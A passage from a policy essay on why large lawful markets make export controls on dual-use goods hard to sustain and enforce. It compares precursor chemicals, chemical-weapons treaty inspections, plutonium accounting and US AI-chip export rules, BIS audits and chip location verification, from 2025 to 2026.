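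The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 therefore covered the powder but exempted the tablets. In 1993 Congress ended the exemption for tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine, which small mail-order firms sold and the big drug companies mostly did not. Pseudoephedrine, which the big companies did sell, remained exempt until a 1996 law, and even then Congress kept the exemption for small packages in blister packs. Federal law did not put all these products behind the counter until 2006. Congress removed the exemption first for the products with the weakest sellers, as Olson's theory would predict.

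Suo relied partly on what participants remembered nearly twenty years later, but the wording of the laws fits their account. The industry also had a reasonable case, since strict rules on cold medicine can place a large burden on the public, as the Indiana estimates show. But the DEA had asked for much lighter rules, mainly paperwork for companies that handled the drugs in bulk. People with colds were no better organised than people harmed by methamphetamine, but the manufacturers lobbied for them because they wanted the same thing on this issue.

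### The chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention

A decade later, a much larger American industry, chemical manufacturing, lobbied for a control. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. It also requires companies to declare plants that handle chemicals that could be used to make such weapons, and sometimes to let inspectors in. The United States signed the convention in 1993, but by early 1997 the Senate had not approved it, and it was due to take effect on 29 April whether or not the United States had joined.

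The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large producers, campaigned for the United States to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricts trade in the chemicals on its lists with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in export sales if the United States stayed out, about 1% of the industry's roughly $60 billion in exports. The estimate came from a lobbying group and was probably high. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

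The chemical industry had other reasons to support the controls. Its representatives had spent years helping negotiators design the declarations and trial inspections, so large companies could accept the final rules. Those companies also didn't want to be associated with nerve gas. Sales to illicit buyers were worth almost nothing to them, whereas the customers that chip controls exclude once provided a quarter of Nvidia's revenue.

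Joining the treaty also made financial sense for the industry as a whole. If companies made a 10% profit on the threatened exports, staying out would have cost them $60 million a year. Officials expected about 2,000 American companies to have to file declarations, most of them short, so the industry would gain from joining as long as compliance cost less than an average of $30,000 a year per company. But a small firm that exported nothing would have to do the paperwork without gaining any sales, and the treaty's opponents in the Senate, led by Jesse Helms, stressed this.

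A large industry tends to prefer a control when rejecting it would lose the industry more lawful customers than accepting it would. The convention's negotiators deliberately created that situation by penalising trade with countries that did not join. The penalty does more harm to industries that export more, so in this case a large lawful market produced support. The convention also helped win support by subjecting foreign competitors to the same inspections. When one government acts alone, its companies can complain that rivals will take their business.

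### American chip rules, 2025 to 2026

The United States sets its chip controls largely alone and faces no treaty penalty for loosening them. In two years it has both tightened and loosened them.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. Earlier controls had applied mainly to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The new rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for about eighteen close allies. Most other countries faced caps, in many cases about 50,000 advanced chips over two years. The administration wanted to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and allied countries, and to stop China obtaining chips through third countries. Nvidia called the rule misguided within hours of its announcement.

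On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, most of whose requirements were due to apply two days later. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes protests at the time from industry and American allies. Commerce made the announcement by press release. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in force, though it was not being enforced.

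In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one. In July the administration allowed sales again. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told President Trump that America was better off if China depended on American chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the decision was "a strategic misstep".

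In December 2025 Trump extended the same reasoning to the H200, a considerably better chip, in return for a 25% charge on the sales. The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January 2026 and gave its purpose as securing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It covers chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and names AMD's MI325X alongside the H200 as an example. AMD therefore gained from a change Nvidia had lobbied hard for. Olson also expected this pattern, in which the largest member of a group tends to bear the burden of securing benefits that smaller members share.

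By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 such chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so if all these sales had gone through, licensed exports would have exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but many did not. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

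The first tightening of 2026 clarified an existing requirement. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, for example in Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, and when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, some sellers could not tell whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May BIS (2026) confirmed that it did. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency was explaining requirements that had existed since 2023. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that wants tighter controls, argues that American firms may have sold an unknown number of chips to these subsidiaries for a year. He adds that the guidance let data centers keep using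 chips they already had. If he is right, an attempt to relieve lawful buyers in friendly countries also let forbidden buyers get chips, because both groups bought in the same places under the same rules.

The November 2026 rule went further and required a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the data-center control by citing the risk that Chinese companies would train models useful for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social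 media companies. The rule also introduced the licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

| Date | Action | Effect on Chinese buyers | Effect on other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued | Harder to buy through third countries | Licences or caps for most countries |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter | None |
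| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | Unclear for subsidiaries abroad | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | None |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips | Looser | None intended |
| May 2026 | Guidance on overseas subsidiaries | Tighter in practice | None |
| November 2026 | Data centers and five countries | Tighter, including rented computing power | Tighter in five countries, with American companies exempt |

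### The scandal and the November rule

A scandal strongly influenced the timing of the November rule. Huang resigned that month over an alleged affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected the executive of spying for China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) notes that BIS published its rule the following week.

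Support for tighter rules predated the scandal. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which relied on six unnamed sources, reports that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick resisted each time, warning that the restrictions would start a trade war. The Commerce Department denied that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confronted Lutnick about it, and did not immediately comment on the rest. When the rule came out, BIS (2026), unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. In *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line".

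Congress had also been working towards tighter controls for months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills in April. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that legislators moved in July to put three China-focused measures into the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced. So the scandal made delay embarrassing for the officials responsible, but it probably did not create a majority for tighter controls. This is consistent with Olson's theory, since a public that will not organise over a small annual benefit may still pay attention to a spy story for a few weeks.

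### What buyers' governments want

Foreign governments helped end the Diffusion Rule, which put limits on most of their countries. The November rule singles out five countries, and their governments have responded more mildly. Malaysia has the most to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about 123.5 billion ringgit. Before BIS published the rule, about half of all financing deals for planned data centers there had already stalled, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

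Even so, Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry asked the US government for clarification and planned to tell all 117 approved projects about the requirements, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, Malaysia advised operators not to host or serve them.

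Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December, when he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was discussing chips exported from Malaysia, whereas the November rule mainly concerns chips going to Malaysia, so he may have had a wider trade negotiation in mind. But the position makes sense given that Malaysia's largest foreign investors this year are the United States, at about 60 billion ringgit, and China and Singapore, at about 38 billion each.

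*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws. Neither government can easily refuse to cooperate while American companies control the supply of the best chips. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. The size of the market gives these governments reasons both to object and to comply, but for now the reason to comply seems stronger.

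American allies further up the supply chain complain instead that American policy is unpredictable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan need stable American rules to plan, and calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". A government that expects Washington to reverse a rule within a year has little reason to spend money or risk goodwill enforcing it.

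### Does commercial weight make chip controls unstable?

The case that large lawful demand helped weaken the controls on AI chips is fairly strong. Between May 2025 and January 2026 the administration loosened the controls three times, each time in a direction that Nvidia wanted. Huang had direct access to the president because his company was at the centre of an investment boom that the president wanted to encourage. A maker of research-reactor fuel would probably not get the same hearing. The November rule also exempts recommender systems and American companies abroad, where lawful business is largest, and it left the H200 policy in place. Bessent, who had pushed for the rule, said days later that no further limits on older chips were needed.

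But a bigger market does not always lead to weaker controls, and some controls tightened in 2026 as sales grew. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in the year to October, and in that period the government closed the gap for overseas subsidiaries and restricted rented computing power for the first time. Even under the looser January policy, BIS had by May approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell. Nvidia, defending its shipments as lawful, said the review had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions.

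Olson's inequality helps explain this because *v* is what a firm would lose under a particular control, and that loss can be small even for an enormous firm. While chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little from the ban. Its reasons to oppose the ban mostly concern later years, when supply may have caught up with demand and Chinese rivals may have taken its customers. If that is right, pressure to loosen the rules should grow when the shortage ends, even if the market has stopped growing by then.

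A large lawful market also contains companies that gain from a ban, such as American cloud providers that compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. In 2025 Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill, but the January 2026 rule contains a similar condition. The exemption for American companies in the five new countries may create more supporters, since it gives American cloud providers in Malaysia an advantage over local ones. The American providers' position is roughly similar to that of the chemical manufacturers in 1997.

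The Diffusion Rule burdened more lawful buyers than any other chip rule, and it is the only one the government abandoned completely. Chip companies and dozens of friendly governments opposed it, and BIS never enforced it. The rules aimed at Chinese buyers have changed repeatedly, but some version has been in force since 2022. The size of lawful demand therefore seems to affect how widely a government can apply a control more than whether it can have one. But this is a single case, and the change of president in January 2025 would explain the end of the Diffusion Rule almost as well.

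China's power accounts for some of the instability. Lutnick feared a trade war, the H20 decision was linked to magnets that China could withhold, and on the day BIS published the November rule Trump worried aloud about a "blow-up with China". These pressures don't depend on how many chips Americans or Malaysians buy. A group that wants stolen uranium can't retaliate by withholding goods, so controls on fissile material would face less of this pressure even if the lawful market for HEU were large.

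Congress may now make the chip controls harder to reverse. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) reported that Huang then returned as chief executive after Trump vouched for him, and that members of both parties called for tougher limits. On 3 December, the day Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. A commerce secretary could not drop that ban with a press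 release, but it could expire in mid-2028, and its supporters might then have to win the argument again.

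## Why diversion is harder to detect in a large lawful flow

Officials enforcing a control have to find violators amid trade that is nearly all lawful. They can screen orders for signs of diversion, visit buyers after delivery, or compare what a site has received with what it still holds. A large lawful flow makes each of these methods harder, for different reasons.

### False alarms

Suppose an agency screens every order, catching 90% of illicit orders but wrongly flagging 2% of lawful ones. At a ratio of 30 to 1, every 1,000 illicit orders come with 30,000 lawful ones. The screen flags 900 illicit orders and 600 lawful ones, so 60% of its flags are right. At 3,000 to 1, the same 1,000 illicit orders come with 3 million lawful ones. The screen still flags 900 illicit orders, but it also flags 60,000 lawful ones, and only about 1.5% of its flags are right. If *s* is the share of illicit orders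 that the screen catches, *f* the share of lawful orders that it flags and *R* the demand ratio, then

share of flags that are right = *s* / (*s* + *fR*).

With 3,000 lawful orders for every illicit one, an investigator would have to check about 68 flagged orders to find one that was illicit. After hearing sixty true explanations, the investigator may well accept a false one. Even a screen that caught every illicit order would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.5% to 1.6%. To bring that share back to 60%, the agency would have to cut wrongful flags from 2% of lawful orders to 0.02%.

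Applying a second test to the flagged orders can clear many of the lawful ones. If the second test is as good as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, 810 illicit orders and 1,200 lawful ones remain flagged, so about 40% of the flagged orders are illicit. But the two tests' mistakes are usually related. For example, a forged letter from a plausible factory might get an order through both.

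The calculation counts orders, but the ratios for acetic anhydride and chips compare quantities. If a factory typically orders 20,000 litres of acetic anhydride at a time and a trafficker orders 200, a ratio of 3,000 to 1 by volume is only 30 to 1 by number of orders. The 90% figure is also optimistic, because smugglers learn which details attract attention and change them.

### Random checks

Inspectors can avoid guessing how smugglers behave by choosing items at random. If illicit buyers have obtained one item in every *R* + 1, the chance that *n* random checks include no diverted item is (*R* / (*R* + 1))^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 × (*R* + 1). For a 95% chance of checking at least one diverted item, inspectors need 92 checks when lawful items outnumber diverted ones by 30 to 1, and about 9,000 when the ratio is 3,000 to 1. If they recognise diversion only half the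 time, they need about twice as many checks.

The number of checks needed depends on the ratio of lawful trade to illicit demand and hardly at all on the size of the market. If lawful trade doubles while illicit demand stays the same, inspectors need about twice as many checks. A small fee on each sale could fund the checks at any ratio, because the revenue would grow with the number of sales. Inspectors have difficulty when trade grows but their budget does not.

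Finding one diverted item matters a great deal if it is bomb material, but much less if it is a chip, because some chips are already known to be diverted. To find a fifth of the diverted chips by random checks, inspectors would have to check a fifth of all chips, or 4.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world stock of about 22 million. This is more practical because one visit can cover a whole data center. If the average visit covered 5,000 H100-equivalents, 880 visits would be enough.

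Inspectors also need to pick chips at random rather than companies. Suppose one smuggler among 200 buyers has bought 1 in every 31 chips. Inspectors who pick companies at random would have to visit 190 of them for a 95% chance of reaching the smuggler. If they instead pick serial numbers at random and visit whoever should have those chips, 92 picks give the same chance. Many of those picks will lead to the same few large buyers, so inspectors will have fewer than 92 companies to visit.

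### Measurement error in plutonium accounts

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Inspectors add up what went in, subtract what came out and what remains, and call any difference "material unaccounted for". Much of the plutonium is in liquids and powders, and some sticks to the pipes, so inspectors have to measure it rather than count it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives 1% (one standard deviation) as the expected accuracy of a plutonium balance at such a plant.

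Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. A measurement error with a standard deviation of 1% is 80 kg, so the plant's annual balance will often show tens of kilograms missing even when nothing has been taken. To limit false alarms to 5% of years, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If someone had taken exactly 132 kg, the measured shortfall would exceed that threshold only half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the amount taken has to be twice as large, about 263 kg, or almost 33 significant quantities.

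A laboratory with 5 kg of plutonium and the same percentage error could reliably detect a loss of about 0.16 kg, or 2% of a significant quantity. The smallest detectable loss reaches one significant quantity at a throughput of about 240 kg a year. The calculation does not depend on the ratio of lawful to illicit demand, so a large lawful flow can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium even if few people want to steal it. Most civilian holdings of fissile material are small, which helps inspectors detect losses.

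More frequent balances help inspectors detect a sudden theft. In one month Rokkasho would handle about 670 kg, and with a 1% error inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kg. They would still struggle to notice a thief who took a little every month, especially if an instrument always read slightly high.

These errors have caused confusion. In 2003 the Japanese government reported that its smaller plant at Tokai had 206 kg less plutonium than its records implied after 25 years of operation. Within months it reduced the figure to 59 kg by re-estimating how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much had decayed.

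Inspectors therefore also rely on containment and surveillance, using seals on containers, cameras in storage rooms and radiation detectors at exits. These show whether anyone has opened or moved something, even if inspectors don't know exactly how much is inside. The number of exits also doesn't grow with the amount of plutonium. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 160 kg of plutonium for months before staff found it in April 2005. The loss was slow to appear in the accounts, but the plutonium was on the floor of a sealed cell and had never left the building. However, this method has to cover every way out, and if a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure everything again with the same 1% error.

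Few of these methods work for an industrial chemical. One per cent of the acetic anhydride traded in 2021–22 was 11 million litres, at least 15 times what Afghan heroin makers needed, so spillage and inaccurate meters could hide all their purchases. Chips have serial numbers and inspectors can count them exactly, but it is hard to find out which building the chips are in.

### When inspection exposes secrets

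Inspectors also need permission to enter. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology explain why governments have agreed to limit some military technologies and not others. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the technology's size and appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

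When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, governments need close inspections to catch cheating. Those inspections also expose a lot of other information if the technology is widely used. In Vaynman and Volpe's example of an agreement to limit armed drones, an inspector checking that a civilian factory makes no armed drones might also learn trade secrets about its power systems and how many military drones the country could build in a war. A nuclear plant is easier to open to foreign inspectors because it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Governments therefore find agreement hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

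Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify once missiles and space rockets could be told apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union was launching spacecraft and missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both kinds of launch. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known launch centers. The United States could now distinguish them by satellite, so it dropped its demand for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

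Between the 1960s and the late 1970s, it became harder to tell military spacecraft from civilian ones. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses were both coming to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

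Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. They judge that 23 cases strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it, and five are neutral. However, they graded the cases themselves, and they put at least one pair of technologies with the same grades in different categories. They grade both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian products, little integrated into armed forces and highly integrated into the civilian economy. Yet they put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons among the cases where inspection is difficult but possible. These categories match the outcomes, since the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological treaty has no verification system.

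Widespread civilian use does not by itself rule out inspection. The chemical industry had as many trade secrets as most industries, but it helped design the inspections. Integration also differs from the demand ratio. A chemical with a single industrial use could have a very high ratio and still be easy to inspect, because inspectors at its few factories would learn little about anything else.

Vaynman and Volpe leave out components such as microprocessors, so applying their theory to AI chips extends it. They say that most of the technologies they excluded would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits any of them. But they add that governments would gain little from limiting many of these technologies, which may be enough to explain the lack of agreements.

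AI chips fit the description of the dead zone quite well. The same processor can serve a shopping website and a weapons laboratory on the same day, and an inspector in a data center may be close to the private data of hundreds of companies. American rules avoid much of this difficulty because they mostly depend on where a chip is and who owns or rents it. An inspector can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without learning what it computes. The November 2026 exemption for recommender systems is harder to check because it depends on what the customer does with the chip.

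### BIS and its inspectors

BIS, the agency that has to detect diverted chips, is small. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed in ten places abroad, with occasional help from two agents who travelled from the United States. They were responsible for every kind of good that BIS controls. The officers carried out most of the 2,988 end-use checks that BIS completed over those two years. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress for about $303 million for BIS, up from about $191 million, and Congress has since provided extra money to hire more officers abroad.

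BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year, but not all of them are on chips and they are not chosen at random. If they were, they would be more than enough to include a diverted item at a ratio of 30 lawful items to each diverted one. Random checks would waste most of an officer's time, so BIS specialists try to pick the riskiest shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, describes specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand in spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at shipments from the past year and another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment, and most did not say whether they used the agency's own guidelines for choosing shipments.

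BIS lacks the automatic screen that the false-alarm calculation assumed. Its software couldn't combine data from different sources or rank shipments by risk. BIS told the auditors it was already working on better tools, which would depend on funding. It rejected their advice to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush.

Even so, the specialists chose much better than they would have at random. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 38 found signs of a violation, and officers could not complete another 94, in some cases because they couldn't find the company. BIS cites the combined figure, almost 20%, as proof that its checks work. Some of the 94 may have innocent explanations, but a company with no office at its stated address is probably the kind of buyer BIS most wants to find.

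BIS then failed to follow up on some of these results. It did not open an investigative lead for 7 of the 38 violations. It also left 15 of the parties in the unfinished checks off an internal watch list used to screen future licence applications, and added another party almost two years late.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered checks on goods already delivered to China and Hong Kong. It states that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported there each year. The share was far below 1% between fiscal 2020 and 2024, when BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million shipments, or about one in 14,600.

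That comparison makes BIS look worse than it is. As BIS pointed out in its reply to the Russia audit, most American exports, such as crops, are outside its authority or pose no threat. A fairer comparison would count only controlled goods, but the China audit does not give that number. The absolute number of checks is more informative. BIS selected 174 in fiscal 2024, up from 62 two years earlier. If it had chosen them at random from a flow with 30 lawful items for each diverted one, the checks would almost certainly have included at least one diverted item, but at 3,000 to 1 the chance would have been less than 6%.

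The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit. Losing track of 99 checks in five years looks like a problem of management and old software, not of more lawful trade. It would exist at any ratio, although a small team watching a huge flow has less time to notice its own mistakes.

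Checks in China are also unlikely to catch the chips that smugglers send there through other countries. The American exporter may have lawfully shipped those chips to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, and an officer would have to visit that buyer to find them missing.

### Setting the large buyers aside

The calculations so far assume that officials know equally little about every lawful buyer. In practice, a few large companies often buy most of the supply, and officials can verify those companies and concentrate on the other buyers. BIS has run such a scheme for "validated end users" since 2007 and opened it to data centers in 2024.

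If large, verified companies buy 80% of the lawful chips and divert none, the ratio of lawful to diverted chips among the remaining buyers falls from 30:1 to 6:1. For acetic anhydride, the EU agency found that a small number of European companies receive about 80% of the internationally traded volume, which suggests a similar reduction, from 3,000:1 to 600:1.

| Lawful to illicit | Flags that are right | Random checks for a 95% chance of meeting one diverted item |
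|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 (chips, large buyers set aside) | 88% | 20 |
| 30 to 1 (chips, all buyers) | 60% | 92 |
| 600 to 1 (acetic anhydride, large buyers set aside) | 7% | about 1,800 |
| 3,000 to 1 (acetic anhydride, all buyers) | 1.5% | about 9,000 |

Setting aside the purchases of large, known buyers is a good reply to the claim that large markets are impossible to police. It works best when a few buyers dominate. Acetic anhydride would need extreme concentration to become as easy to screen as chips, because officials would have to set aside 99% of the lawful trade to bring the ratio of lawful to diverted trade down to 30 to 1.

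The weak point in exempting verified buyers from routine screening is the assumption that they divert nothing. In the chip example, illicit buyers want 100 units for every 3,000 sold lawfully, and large companies receive 2,400 of the lawful units. If 1% of those are diverted, illicit buyers get 24 units, about a quarter of what they want, from companies that officials don't routinely screen. The charges against employees of Supermicro suggest that a company's size and reputation don't rule out diversion. Officials can exempt large buyers from routine screening, but they still need to count those buyers' chips from time to time.

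### How chip location verification works

A chip could also report roughly where it is. In the most common proposal, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret built-in key to prove its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 km in a millisecond, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km.

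*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, concludes that locating a chip by how quickly it replies to a server is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther from the server, but can't make it seem closer than it is, so a fast reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. GPS signals also don't penetrate data centers well.

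Location verification would be very cheap if it worked. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that IAPS researchers thought the software update might cost less than $1 million, and estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 servers worldwide at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, or less than a dollar for each H100-equivalent in the world's stock. The system could check every connected chip every day, so inspectors would no longer have to rely on a sample.

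Opponents of tracking chips' locations argue that lawful companies would bear most of the burden. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that these companies would spend their time dealing with false positives while smugglers kept hiding behind middlemen. The physics supports the concern about false positives. A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable can also cause delay.

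*AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from South Korea. In mid-2024, a message between two of Microsoft's data-center regions there typically took 10 milliseconds to go and return. In that time, a signal in fibre could reach a point 1,000 km away and come back, and Beijing is within 1,000 km of Seoul. To rule out that a chip is in mainland China, about 390 km away across the Yellow Sea, a server in Seoul would need a reply from it within 2.6 milliseconds, or 3.9 if both sides could be sure that the signal went through fibre. A lawful chip elsewhere in South Korea could fail that test every time.

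Some of these false alarms are easy to remove. Congestion can only slow a reply, so the server can send many pings and keep the fastest reply. If congestion delays one ping in five and the delays are independent, the chance that it delays ten in a row is about one in ten million. Repetition doesn't help when the cable takes a long route, where the obvious remedy is a server closer to the chip. The LessWrong post suggests comparing the signed reply with an ordinary ping to the chip's stated internet address. Congestion should delay both equally, so any large difference suggests that someone is relaying the signed message to a chip elsewhere. A smuggler could defeat the comparison by slowing the ordinary pings too.

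Missing responses are a bigger problem than slow ones. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, so the system has to treat chips that stop responding as suspicious. Lawful chips also stop responding when they break, sit in a warehouse or belong to a data center with no internet connection. Suppose there are 30 lawful chips for every diverted one, and no diverted chip responds. If 1% of lawful chips don't respond either, about 77% of the unresponsive chips are diverted. If 10% of lawful chips don't respond, the figure is 25%. At 3,000 to 1, it would be 3% even if only 1% of lawful chips didn't respond, so chips are a much better candidate for this kind of tracking than a good with a ratio like that of acetic anhydride.

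The cost of investigating alarms depends on how many alarms one investigation can resolve. If 2% of lawful chips caused an alarm and each alarm needed its own $5,000 investigation, the average cost would be $100 per lawful chip, far more than the cost of the servers. But a network fault usually affects a whole building, and if one investigation resolves 5,000 alarms, the average falls to two cents per lawful chip.

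Supporters of location verification don't expect it to catch every smuggler, and Senator Cotton's office concedes that no tool is foolproof. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published in AI Frontiers, makes the more modest argument that location data would show BIS where to send its few officers. That seems the right standard, because even if only a quarter of the alarms were right, officers who followed them would find diverted chips about eight times as often as they would by visiting at random.

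### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether an exported AI chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By July the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill was due to include the act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman endorsed the act and two other bills on 3 December, his first sign of support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has not yet passed the act.

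Under the act, Commerce could require pings, but it could instead accept inspections of the buyer's site or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A dishonest buyer could lie in a statement, and the shortage of officers would again limit inspections.

The inspections may be too predictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The calculation for random checks fails if buyers know the date, because a smuggler can borrow or rent enough chips to pass the count. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the committee gave Commerce up to a year to introduce the requirement, whereas the 2025 bill gave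 it 180 days.

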